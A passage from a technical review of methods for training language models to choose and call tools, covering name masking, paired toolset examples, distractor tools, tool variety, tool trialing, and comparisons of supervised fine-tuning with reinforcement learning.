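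No study here identifies a share of masked examples that suits every model. Lin and colleagues varied the share for only one small model, and the 30% in PAFT covers three kinds of change, none of which uses random names. A developer could train models with different shares and test each one with the original names, random names, and a familiar name on a tool that does a different job. A model that fails only the third test needs training examples in which the tool with the familiar name is the wrong choice.

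## Choosing training examples that make the model compare tools

Masking tool names stops a model from linking a query to a name, but it doesn't by itself give the model practice in choosing between tools that do nearly the same job. Other methods provide that practice by changing the toolset while keeping the query the same. If the right answer to a query is sometimes a basic tool, sometimes a better tool and sometimes no tool, a model that always picks the same tool name for that query will get some training examples wrong.

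### How GenTool builds its examples

He and colleagues started with 800 queries from UltraTool, a public dataset, each of which needs one tool. They built GenTool's data from these in five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a weaker version of the query's tool, which has the same format but does less of what the query asks.
2. GPT-4o writes ten new queries for each pair of tools. The weaker tool suits these queries, and the original tool only partly answers them.
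3. GPT-4o writes the correct call for each combination of query and tool.
4. The software puts together several toolsets for each query, with and without the suitable tools, and fills the remaining places with similar tools.
5. The model learns to rank the whole toolset and then call the tool it ranked first.

The result was 834 new tools and 26,042 training examples. To see what this means for a single query, take the calendar assistant's question: "Is 14 February at the weekend, and have I set any reminders for it?" `calendar_agenda` answers all of it, and `weekday_lookup` is the weaker version, which gives only the day of the week. The query then appears in four training examples. ("Others" are the irrelevant tools, in any order.)

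| Suitable tools on offer | Correct ranking | Tool to call |
|---|---|---|
| None | `generate_response`, others | `generate_response` |
| `calendar_agenda` | `calendar_agenda`, `generate_response`, others | `calendar_agenda` |
| `weekday_lookup` | `weekday_lookup`, `generate_response`, others | `weekday_lookup` |
| Both | `calendar_agenda`, `weekday_lookup`, `generate_response`, others | `calendar_agenda` |

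He and colleagues call the top two rows a zero-to-one pair, because a suitable tool becomes available, and the bottom two a weak-to-strong pair.

A model that ignores the toolset does best here by giving `calendar_agenda` a probability of 1/2 and the other two answers 1/4 each. Its average loss on the choice of tool is then ½ log 2 + ½ log 4, or about 1.04, and more training can't reduce it. A model that takes the toolset into account can bring the loss close to zero.

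GenTool doesn't change the tool names, so a model could still use one shortcut, which is to memorise an order of preference for this query: `calendar_agenda` if it is there, otherwise `weekday_lookup`, otherwise no tool. That order fits all four rows without the model reading any descriptions. But it would not help with a tool absent from training, and Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 92.8% of cases that paired a familiar query with an unseen tool, so it must have learned more than lists of names. Masking the names as well would remove the shortcut.

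### How much the pairs help

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool after different kinds of training.

| Training | Examples | Right tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.52 |
| Ordinary data, one correct tool per query | At most 800 | 48.09 |
| One example from each GenTool pair | About half of GenTool's | 60.47 |
| GenTool without ranking | 26,042 | 83.68 |
| GenTool | 26,042 | 90.15 |

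The 42-point gap between ordinary data and GenTool overstates the benefit of pairing, because GenTool had more than thirty times as many examples. Training on half of each pair is a fairer comparison, and full GenTool training beat it by 30 points. The amount of data probably doesn't explain that 30-point gap, because GenTool training with only 30% of its data still reached 78.61%, higher than three of the four models trained on half of each pair.

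Leaving out the ranking lowered Llama's score by 6.5 points and Mistral-7B's by 10.9. Ranking may help because the model has to consider every tool before choosing one, or simply because each example then contains more to learn from. Llama called the tool it had ranked first 99.4% of the time, but its rankings correctly separated useful tools from irrelevant ones in only 80.1% of cases.

The pairs also help as examples in a prompt, without any training. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with one pair of each kind in the prompt, and to 79.2% with only half of the paired examples. A single related example had lowered the score, but pairs in which the answer changes with the toolset seem to discourage the model from copying the answer.

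### Smaller gains on new queries

GenTool's advantage over the best baseline depends heavily on whether the test query was in the training data.

| Test group | Average gain over the best baseline (points) |
|---|---|
| Seen query, seen tool | 34.1 |
| Seen query, unseen tool | 18.4 |
| Unseen query, seen tool | 3.2 |
| Unseen query, unseen tool | 2.8 |

GenTool mainly stops the model from repeating the answers it was trained on, which are always wrong for the seen queries in this test. On new queries, training on half of each pair works almost as well. The overall gain looks large because 84% of the test cases use seen queries. A developer whose users will mostly ask new questions should expect a gain closer to 3 points than 30.

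He and colleagues also trained Llama on each kind of pair separately. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama chose the right tool.

| Test group | Both kinds | Zero-to-one only | Weak-to-strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen query, unseen tool | 92.8 | 63.3 | 90.2 |
| Seen query, seen tool | 88.6 | 74.5 | 31.6 |
| Unseen query, unseen tool | 80.6 | 74.8 | 84.4 |
| Unseen query, seen tool | 91.6 | 85.7 | 73.9 |

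They say a model trained only on weak-to-strong pairs struggles to recognise when no tool fits. That could explain its score on unseen queries with seen tools, since some of those cases need no tool. It can't explain the 31.6%, because they describe that group as always offering a suitable tool. More likely, the model repeated the weaker tool it had been trained to use for the same query. On unseen queries with unseen tools, training on weak-to-strong pairs alone did slightly better than training on the full data, but only by 17 cases out of 448.

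Some of what the model learned may be GPT-4o's labelling habits. In one printed example, a user asks for the exact pick-up and drop-off times of car rental reservation ABC123. The labelled answer is a call to `simple_car_rental` with only the reservation code, but that tool returns a rental status and a cost, not times, and its schema lists four other required parameters. The trained model produces exactly this call, which a model that followed the schema closely would not make. In another example, a user wants a microwave repaired, and two of the tools take the same seven details under different names, but only one of these tools counts as correct.

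### Similar tools as distractors

GenTool always fills its toolsets with similar tools, so its results don't show how much the distractors matter. In *Look Before You Leap*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2024) tested their effect with 977 ChatGPT plugins, keeping 77 out of training. They grouped the tools by the embeddings of their descriptions, then trained models on toolsets drawn in different ways.

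When the distractors came from other groups, the model did very well on the training tools but poorly on the unseen ones. When they came from the same group as the correct tool, it did worse on the training tools and much better on the unseen ones. Random distractors gave middling results on both. According to Gui and colleagues, unrelated distractors make the choice too easy, so the model never learns to tell similar tools apart. The same pattern could arise if the unseen-tool test contained more similar tools than the training-tool test.

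The mixture that gave the best results drew only a fifth of its toolsets from a single group, so a small share of hard choices in training evidently helps a lot.

In *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024) found the same with far less data. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 555 examples covering 173 invented tools. In 75 of the examples, all the tools offered closely resembled the right one, such as one tool that opens a bank account by the person's name and another that opens it by account number. Without those 75 examples, the model got six fewer queries right out of 100 on a test of weather tools it had never seen.

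They also tested whether a model would learn to choose by position, by training it on toolsets in which the correct tool always came first. The model lost only 5 points on the weather test, so it can't have relied much on position. The training examples also include a written explanation of each choice, which may have steered the model towards the descriptions. Shortening these explanations lowered scores by up to 19 points.

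*Confucius* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces similar tools gradually. The model first trains with only the tools it needs, then with others from the same category, and finally with similar tools that a retriever finds for the query. After each round, ChatGPT writes more examples like the ones the model was least sure of. One risk is that the model has nothing to compare in the first stage, so it can do well by linking queries to tool names.

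### More kinds of tools

A simpler approach is to train on more tools. If the number of examples is fixed, each tool then appears less often, and a pattern the model learns from one tool is more likely to fail on another.

Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, tested whether training on a wider variety of tools improves accuracy on new ones. They had ChatGPT write full documentation from short descriptions of public APIs. Language models then played the user, the assistant and the tool, which produced 3,938 examples for 426 tools without calling any real APIs. The researchers trained Vicuna-13B on the same number of examples spread over 10, 40, 100 or 400 tools. Accuracy on new tools, as judged by GPT-4, rose steadily from 51% with 10 tools to 70% with 400.

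The 19-point gain is unlikely to be chance if this test used the same 100 queries as the study's main test. But 400 tools also cover many more subjects than 10, and hundreds of queries written for a single tool are bound to repeat one another. The experiment shows that spreading the examples across more tools helps, but not which of these differences matters most.

Varied data can also make up for a small dataset. ToolAlpaca-13B, which was trained on a small, varied dataset, made a fully correct call in 83.7% of cases on the eight unseen image tools from GPT4Tools. The GPT4Tools model scored 90.6%, but it had trained on 71,000 examples produced in the same way as the test.

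In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 373 working tools for general use, finance, medicine, biology and academic research. Their software runs the tools first, then has a language model write a question that the results answer, so every question has a known answer that the tools can produce. Each task comes with 15 to 50 randomly chosen tools. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on this data and tested it on nine outside benchmarks.

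Three of their comparisons bear on variety:

| What changed | Number of examples | Result on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from one domain, then up to four | Fixed at 12,000 | Scores rose |
| More web-research tasks, always with the same search and browsing tools | 12,000 to 48,000 | Lower scores than with 12,000 varied examples |
| New combinations of finance tools, compared with tools from new domains | 12,000 to 48,000 for both | New domains helped more and for longer |

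The fixed set of 12,000 examples gives the clearest evidence that variety itself helps. The web-research comparison is more striking but less controlled, because its questions differ as well as its tools. In the last comparison, both training sets contained a similar number of distinct toolsets, so new kinds of tools seem to matter more than new combinations of old ones.

Part of the benefit may come from covering the right subjects, since the added tools and the outside benchmarks both include finance and medicine. Variety also has limits. On Toolathlon, which draws on 604 tools from 32 applications, the final model solved only 8.3% of tasks, up from 0.9% for the untuned model.

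Training a model on a narrow task can make it worse at others. Other researchers trained WebExplorer-8B for web research, starting from the same Qwen model. It scored 17.8% on a benchmark that uses a medical records system, while the untuned model scored 38.4%.

Training on a wide range of tools doesn't teach a model when to decline. On their 77 unseen tools, Gui and colleagues found that ToolAlpaca-13B handled 90.3% of the queries that had a suitable tool but declined only 2.7% of those that had none. Their own 13-billion-parameter model, whose training included many queries with no suitable tool, handled 91.5% of the first group and declined 88.0% of the second. ToolAlpaca was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to decline by calling a special tool that was not part of its training.

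A model can still memorise tools when it is trained on a wide variety of them, as ToolGen did when it learned to find nearly 47,000 tools by their tokens. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a familiar name on a tool with a new job, so we don't know whether varied training would stop a model from assuming that the tool still does its old job.

### Questions about how tools work

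Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *METATOOL*, add a different kind of example, in which the model answers questions about what a tool does instead of solving a task. They run the tools and record the situation before each call, the call itself and the situation afterwards. They then hide one of these parts and ask the model to supply it, so the recording provides the answers and no expert has to write them.

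One of their toolsets edits a string of letters. `Add` appends a letter and the one after it in the alphabet, and `Swap` exchanges a letter with its neighbour. These questions, made up for that toolset, illustrate the six types:

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The string is "ab". What does `Swap(a)` produce? | "ba" |
| Decision | Which call turns "ab" into "ba"? | `Swap(a)` |
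| Reversal | `Swap(a)` produced "ba". What was the string before? | "ab" |
| Valid input | Can `Swap(c)` run on "ab"? | No |
| Possible output | Can one call turn "ab" into "b"? | No |
| Counterfactual | `Swap(a)` turned "ab" into "ba". What would `Add(c)` have produced instead? | "abcd" |

On three planning tasks, a Llama 3 model trained only on worked solutions solved 9.5%, 19.2% and 8.2% of new cases. Adding the questions to the training data raised these rates to 32.1%, 37.5% and 30.1%. Training only on the questions gave 15.5%, 31.0% and 10.0%, which was also better than training only on solutions. The tests used the same tools as the training, so they show better use of known tools but not generalisation to new ones.

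On ToolBench, adding the questions raised the pass rate by an average of 10.7 points for new instructions with known tools, 8.4 points for tools from new categories and 2.8 points for new tools in known categories. The last figure comes from only 200 queries and could easily be off by several points. A bigger problem is that the questions added 650,000 examples to 126,000 solutions. Wang and colleagues did not compare them with the same amount of other tool-use data, so the gains may come from the extra data rather than the type of question.

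### Checking the two best candidates

The methods so far change the training data. ToolVerifier also adds a comparison when the model is in use:

1. The fine-tuned model picks a tool.
2. The software removes that tool from the list, and the model picks again.
3. A second model writes a question that brings out the difference between the two picks.
4. The second model answers the question from the user's request.
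5. The fine-tuned model chooses between the two tools with that answer in its prompt.

For two air-pollution tools, the question was whether the user wanted current levels or a forecast. A developer can prepare this question in advance because it depends only on the two tools. The second model checks each parameter value in a similar way.

Mekala and colleagues tested this on 17 unseen tools for weather, travel booking, home search and cat pictures. The tools came from a benchmark called ToolBench, which is unrelated to Qin and colleagues' dataset of the same name.

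| Set-up | Right tool (%) | Whole call correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat model, not fine-tuned | 88.1 | 76.4 |
| Fine-tuned, no checks | 94.3 | 81.4 |
| Fine-tuned, tool check only | 96.7 | 83.6 |
| Fine-tuned, both checks | 96.7 | 89.5 |

Checking the choice of tool added about 2 points and checking the parameters added about 6, so most of the gain came from the parameters rather than from choosing between tools. The model already chose tools well, which left little room for improvement. The fine-tuned model only chooses the tool, and the parameters come from a prompt with three example calls to that tool. A developer who has only a schema for a new tool might therefore get worse results.

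### Trying a tool before using it

Comparing tool descriptions doesn't help when the descriptions are vague or wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* presents ToolMaster, a method that trains a smaller model to test tools before relying on them. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solves ToolBench queries by planning, trying the tools with sample inputs and correcting its mistakes. The smaller model learns to reproduce these runs, then trains with RL that rewards correct answers in the right format.

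In one example, the model must work out how many more letters there are in Lori Lyons's first name than in that of Frances Freeling Broderip's sibling. The trained model first tests `extract_first_name` on both names in the question. It then finds the sibling, Tom Hood, counts the letters and gives the correct answer, which is one. A model trained with ToolRL instead invents a parameter called `output_format`, gets repeated errors and gives up.

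The table shows the percentage of ToolHop questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. ToolHop is a benchmark outside the training data, and answering its questions requires using several tools in sequence.

| Training | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| SFT on successful runs | 27.4 |
| ToolRL | 32.5 |
| ToolLLM's method | 34.0 |
| ToolMaster | 37.4 |

The researchers also trained a version on direct solutions, using the same two stages, to isolate the effect of the trials. On StableToolBench, a more stable version of the ToolBench tests, this version scored 61.5% and ToolMaster scored 66.4%, so trials and self-correction together added about 5 points.

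They then sorted ToolHop's tools into three groups by their similarity to the training tools. ToolMaster made more successful calls than the version without trials in every group, with the largest gains for the least and the most similar tools. Its advantage was also larger on questions that needed at least one unfamiliar tool than on questions that needed only familiar ones. On 330 questions that required tools from all three groups, the version without trials called the most familiar tools more often than the others, while ToolMaster called all three groups about equally often.

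We would expect this if trials make up for a lack of experience with a tool, but that doesn't explain why the gains were smaller for tools of medium similarity. The unfamiliar tools are also only relatively unfamiliar. One low-similarity pair consists of a tool that extracts the first letter of a text and another that returns a random word with a given beginning.

Trials are most useful when a mistake produces an error message or an obviously odd result. They would help less in the map sandbox's description trap, where the old ticket tool still returns a plausible number and the change appears only in the description.

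The increase in calls on StableToolBench was small, at 5.8 per query compared with 5.6 for ToolLLM's method, though the ToolRL model needed only 3.6. Side effects are a more serious concern. Testing a tool that looks up a name is harmless, but a test of another tool could send a real email or cancel a real booking. The researchers recommend strict safeguards or an isolated test environment for tools that change data.

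## Choosing between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Many researchers expect RL to generalise better than SFT, a view often summarised as "SFT memorises, RL generalises". The best-known evidence for this comes from a card game and a navigation task. In later comparisons on tool use, the size of RL's advantage depended heavily on how researchers did the SFT and what they changed in the test.

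### Where the idea comes from

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. One is a card game in which the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other is a navigation task in which the model gives compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule, so the model can adapt by following it, much as a tool-calling model can adapt to a revised schema.

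The experiments took a model that had already had some SFT and trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rule.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
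| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT made the model worse under the new rule every time, and RL made it better. The SFT model's performance in navigation probably collapsed because the model kept giving compass directions, which the new rule doesn't accept.

RL's gains depended partly on letting the model retry after a program checked its answer and returned the result. In the text card game, RL with a single attempt added only 0.5 points under the new rule, while RL with up to ten attempts added 6.0. RL also failed completely without some SFT first, because the model's long, rambling replies earned no reward. After too much SFT, however, RL could not stop the model from applying the old rule.

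### Why RL might generalise better

In SFT, each training step makes every token of the example more likely, including details that don't matter, such as the order of the arguments. In GRPO, attempt *i* at a query gets an advantage of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where *r*ᵢ is its own reward, and training favours attempts with a positive advantage. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, argue that this encourages a model to learn what a call means, because a correct call earns the full reward whatever the order of its arguments.

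They also argue that SFT on another model's reasoning teaches only the surface features of that reasoning. In an example from *ToolRL*, an SFT model has learned phrases like "but wait", yet still calls a tool that doesn't suit the request.

Neither argument explains why RL would make a model read schemas when a remembered call earns the same reward. Another possibility is that RL changes the model less, because it only strengthens calls the model already makes some of the time, so the model might keep more of its original ability to follow instructions. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

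### One call under four rewards

ToolRL adds a format score, *F*, to the correctness score from the ticket-tool example. *F* is 1 if the output has all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise:

*r* = *F* + 6*R*/*S* − 3

Zhang and colleagues trained the Tool-N1 models with a simpler reward, which is 1 if both the format and the entire call are correct, and 0 otherwise.

Laskar and colleagues use

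*r* = max(0, 0.2 + 0.3*n* + 0.5*a* − 0.1*e*)

for output that parses, and 0 for output that doesn't. Here *n* is the share of the required calls that have the right tool name, *a* is the average share of correct arguments in those calls, and *e* is the number of surplus calls. If no tool fits the query, the reward is 1 for making no call and 0 for making any.

*MATCH* proposes a reward that gives 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right parameter names and 0.3 for the right values. Each part counts only if the previous one is correct. The reward also includes a small format bonus.

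Suppose the user asks for an adult ticket price. The table scores three well-formatted calls.

| Call | ToolRL | Tool-N1 | Laskar and colleagues | MATCH, without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right tool, `mode` set to 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| `get_child_cost_by_name`, right arguments | 2.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

ToolRL gives the last two calls the same reward, although one looks up the wrong kind of ticket. This could encourage memorisation if a new tool takes the same parameters as an old one, since a call to the old tool would still earn most of the reward. The all-or-nothing reward avoids this, but if every attempt at a query contains a mistake, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that query.

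The experiments conflict on which problem is worse. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 84.8% on single-turn calls from the Berkeley leaderboard with the all-or-nothing reward and 82.6% with partial credit for the format and tool name. *MATCH* retrained a model of the same size on ToolRL's 4,000 examples and got the opposite result. Its overall leaderboard score was 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward, 57.7% with ToolRL's reward and 59.6% with *MATCH*'s own. Zhang and colleagues' partial credit ignored the parameters, and they used many more training examples. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

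### ToolRL and Tool-N1 compared with SFT

*ToolRL* compares GRPO with SFT on the same 4,000 examples. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) and on API-Bank.

| Model | BFCL, untuned | BFCL, SFT | BFCL, RL | API-Bank, untuned | API-Bank, SFT | API-Bank, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
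| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 59.1 |

RL did better in every comparison except one, where the two methods tied. But part of its lead comes from SFT lowering scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model on API-Bank, RL finished 17.6 points ahead of SFT but only 2.2 points ahead of the untuned model. The same model answered 69.6% of a set of web-search questions correctly before training, 30.4% after SFT and 72.0% after RL.

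Such a large drop suggests that something was wrong with this particular SFT. Its examples contained reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, which may not have suited the smaller models. A quarter of the examples had masked names, but masking that many evidently didn't prevent the drop. *MATCH* uses the same SFT scores, so it isn't independent evidence against SFT.

*ToolRL* also claims that RL generalises to declining irrelevant tools. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model declined them more often after RL than after SFT (84.9% compared with 75.1%), but the smallest Qwen model and Llama did better after SFT, by about 15 points each.

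Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller difference between SFT and RL when they trained on 5,518 ToolACE examples. On the leaderboard's single-turn calls, SFT scored 81.5% without reasoning in the examples and 82.7% with it, while RL scored 83.2%. Removing the reasoning made SFT slightly worse, so imitating another model's reasoning can't explain why SFT scored lower than RL here.

### A controlled study of six model sizes

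Laskar and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA for SFT and GRPO for RL, and also tried SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. A call had to match the reference in full to count as correct. There were three training corpora:

| Corpus | Training examples | Need several calls at once | Need no call |
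|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 56,443 | 54.2% | 0% |
| ToolACE | 9,715 | 17.2% | 56.1% |
| Glaive | 46,204 | 0% | 73.3% |

A fourth training set mixed up to 20,000 examples from each.

When the test questions came from the same corpus as the training data, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two and the combination in one. SFT also beat the untuned model every time. Its lead over GRPO on xLAM was 6.4 points for the smallest model and 2.9 for the largest. On Glaive, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other at every size.

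When the training and test sets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over SFT was less than one point. In 18 of the 54, the model trained on a mixture that included examples from the test corpus. Without those 18, GRPO was best in 25 of 36 settings, and its average lead was 1.4 points.

### Transfer from one corpus to another

The average hides large differences between corpora. This table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six model sizes.

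| Training corpus | Test corpus | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7 | 75.3 | 62.6 |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0 | 23.2 | 28.0 |

SFT on one corpus almost never improved results on another, and in five of the six rows the average was below that of the untuned models. GRPO usually helped a little. With SFT, the models therefore learned mostly what was specific to the training corpus, but this doesn't necessarily mean they memorised tools. Glaive's questions never need more than one call at once and usually need none, while more than half of xLAM's need several. Laskar and colleagues suggest that Glaive's narrow format caused the poor transfer to xLAM. The two smallest models lost more than 20 points,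 while the largest gained two.

Training with GRPO on ToolACE made three of the six models far worse on xLAM. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 76.6% to 41.4%, while the 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly. Many ToolACE examples need no call, so GRPO may have taught some models to call too few tools. But the changes didn't follow model size, which could also mean that the training was unstable. Laskar and colleagues don't break down the errors, so the cause is unclear.

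The mixture gave the best overall results across the three test sets, although models trained only on the matching corpus scored higher on each. With SFT, the mixture averaged 82.5% on xLAM, 30.2% on ToolACE and 45.9% on Glaive, compared with 87.8%, 30.5% and 46.7% for the matched models. The mixture is a sensible default, but these results don't show that mixing improves transfer to a new corpus. Testing that would require training on two of the corpora and testing on the third. Laskar and colleagues also don't measure how many tools the corpora share, so a new corpus may include some familiar tools.

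### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on the same corpus it had trained on.

| Corpus | Untuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

LoRA may have done better because it preserves more of the pretrained model, as the researchers suggest. But full fine-tuning left the model below its starting point on two corpora, even though the test questions resembled the training data. We would expect a model that had simply memorised its training tools to do well on such questions. The researchers tried only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, which could have been a poor choice. They also compared the methods at only one model size and only on familiar corpora, so we don't know how LoRA affects transfer.

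### Why renaming favoured RL much more

In the map sandbox, by contrast, RL was far more robust than SFT when tools had random names. Lv and colleagues attribute this to RL's penalties, which they say force the model to read the descriptions. This is a hypothesis, since the tools stayed the same throughout their RL training.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

| | Lv and colleagues | Laskar and colleagues | What we know |
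|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the test | Altered names, descriptions and rules | A new corpus with ordinary names | Partly tested: the sandbox's SFT model coped well with synonyms and badly with random names |
| Training data | Twelve tools with fixed names | Thousands of tools | Partly tested: altered examples made SFT more robust, but nobody varied the number of tools |
| Weights trained in SFT | All | Small added matrices (LoRA) | Conjecture for renamed tools |
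| Scoring | Final answer after several calls | One reply, compared with a reference | Conjecture: RL may owe part of its lead to recovering from errors |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Six Qwen3 models | Not tested |

The first row has the best support because it comes from a single pair of trained models. A new corpus with sensible names is more like the synonym test than the random-name test, so we expect only a small gap.

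RL was also nine points ahead in the sandbox before anything changed, whereas SFT was usually ahead on familiar data in Laskar and colleagues' study. The sandbox's long tasks may suit RL better. An experiment to separate these explanations would train four models on the same examples, using SFT and RL, each with LoRA and with all weights updated. It would then test them with the original names, random names, and familiar names given to tools that do a different job.

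### SFT with more varied data

Several papers argue that the problem lies in the data used for SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes it to training prompts that never change. If every card game in training counts a king as 10, a model can ignore the stated rule and still answer correctly. The same is true of a tool description that never changes. With varied prompts, SFT models followed new instructions without getting worse at the original task.

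Varied prompts don't prepare a model for harder problems, such as card games with five cards. Including worked reasoning in the examples helped with these. Models trained with both varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or beat RL on the paper's benchmarks. This shows that SFT can generalise, but it doesn't explain why RL did better in Chu and colleagues' experiments, where the RL models also trained on a single rule.

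*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the training data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the generalisation gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images and text.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT does about as well as RL in mathematics when both train on the same number of questions. It also analyses a simplified model in which each problem has *K* possible solution methods. In this model, SFT generalises to new problems if each method they need accounts for at least 1/log *K* of the training answers, while RL generalises whatever the mix of methods. With 100 methods, the threshold is about 22%, so at most four methods can reach it at once, and SFT generalises only to those.

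For tool use, the evidence for varied training examples is stronger than for reasoning. Altered examples made SFT much more robust in the map sandbox, whereas reasoning added only 1.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Song and colleagues' results on planning tasks showed that RL also needs variety.

### SFT before RL

Running SFT before RL had little benefit in these studies when the total amount of data stayed the same. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model trained with SFT on half the data and RL on the other half scored 83.2%, the same as with RL alone. In *ToolRL*, running SFT on 400 examples before RL gave worse results than applying RL directly to the untuned model. The starting models in both studies could already follow instructions, unlike the one Chu and colleagues used.

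SFT can also determine whether a model keeps using tools during RL. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model two tools, one for zooming in on images and one for running Python code. It fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on a different SFT dataset of similar total length. The tool-using examples had one call in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The three copies then went through the same RL, which rewarded only correct final answers.

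| Calls per tool-using example in SFT | Average reasoning before each call | Attempts that used a tool after RL | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 623 tokens | 75% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 302 tokens | 21% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Four or more | 161 tokens | 5% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The model that had seen the most calls in SFT almost stopped using tools. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simplified equation in which *I*, the share of attempts that use a tool, changes at the rate *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the accuracy of those attempts and *D* is the accuracy of the others. Tool use therefore grows only while attempts with a tool are more accurate than attempts without one.

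Too little reasoning before each call may have made the calls less useful. A model trained on only the examples with the longest reasoning, about a quarter of the original text, did better after RL on all five benchmarks than one trained on the full set. It also did better than a model trained on a random selection of similar size. But none of the three original models benefited from having tools after RL, so a good final score doesn't show that a model has learned to use them.

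### Which method to choose

If the tools will stay the same and there are plenty of correct example calls, SFT with LoRA is the best first choice. It gave the best results on familiar data at nearly every model size, and it needs much less compute than RL. If the only examples come from a public corpus that doesn't resemble the tools the model will use, the developer should test the untuned model first, since SFT on them can make it worse.

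For a model that will meet many new tools with clear names, a mixture of corpora is a better starting point than any single corpus. GRPO may be worth trying on the same mixture if a gain of a point or two would matter. The developer should then test each saved version on data from outside the mixture, because GRPO sometimes lowered scores sharply on such data.

RL is more attractive when tool names change or when tools return errors that the model has to act on. Teaching a model to recover from errors requires running the tools, or a safe imitation of them, during training and showing it the results. ToolRL, Tool-N1 and Laskar and colleagues' study base their rewards only on comparing a call with a reference, so they can use ordinary SFT data but can't teach recovery. Either way, the tool definitions should vary during training. A team that can't run RL can add altered examples to its SFT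 data instead.

If a model rarely writes a valid call, RL has few good attempts to reward. A short round of SFT can fix this, and *ToolRL* found that 400 examples were enough to teach the format. Stopping SFT at that point lowers the risk of the kind of over-training that RL couldn't undo in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

Compute may determine which method to choose. ToolRL made 15 passes through 4,000 examples with four attempts at each, so the model had to generate 240,000 replies. Laskar and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal compute, so the small transfer advantage they found for GRPO might disappear if SFT used the same amount of compute to train on more, and more varied, examples.
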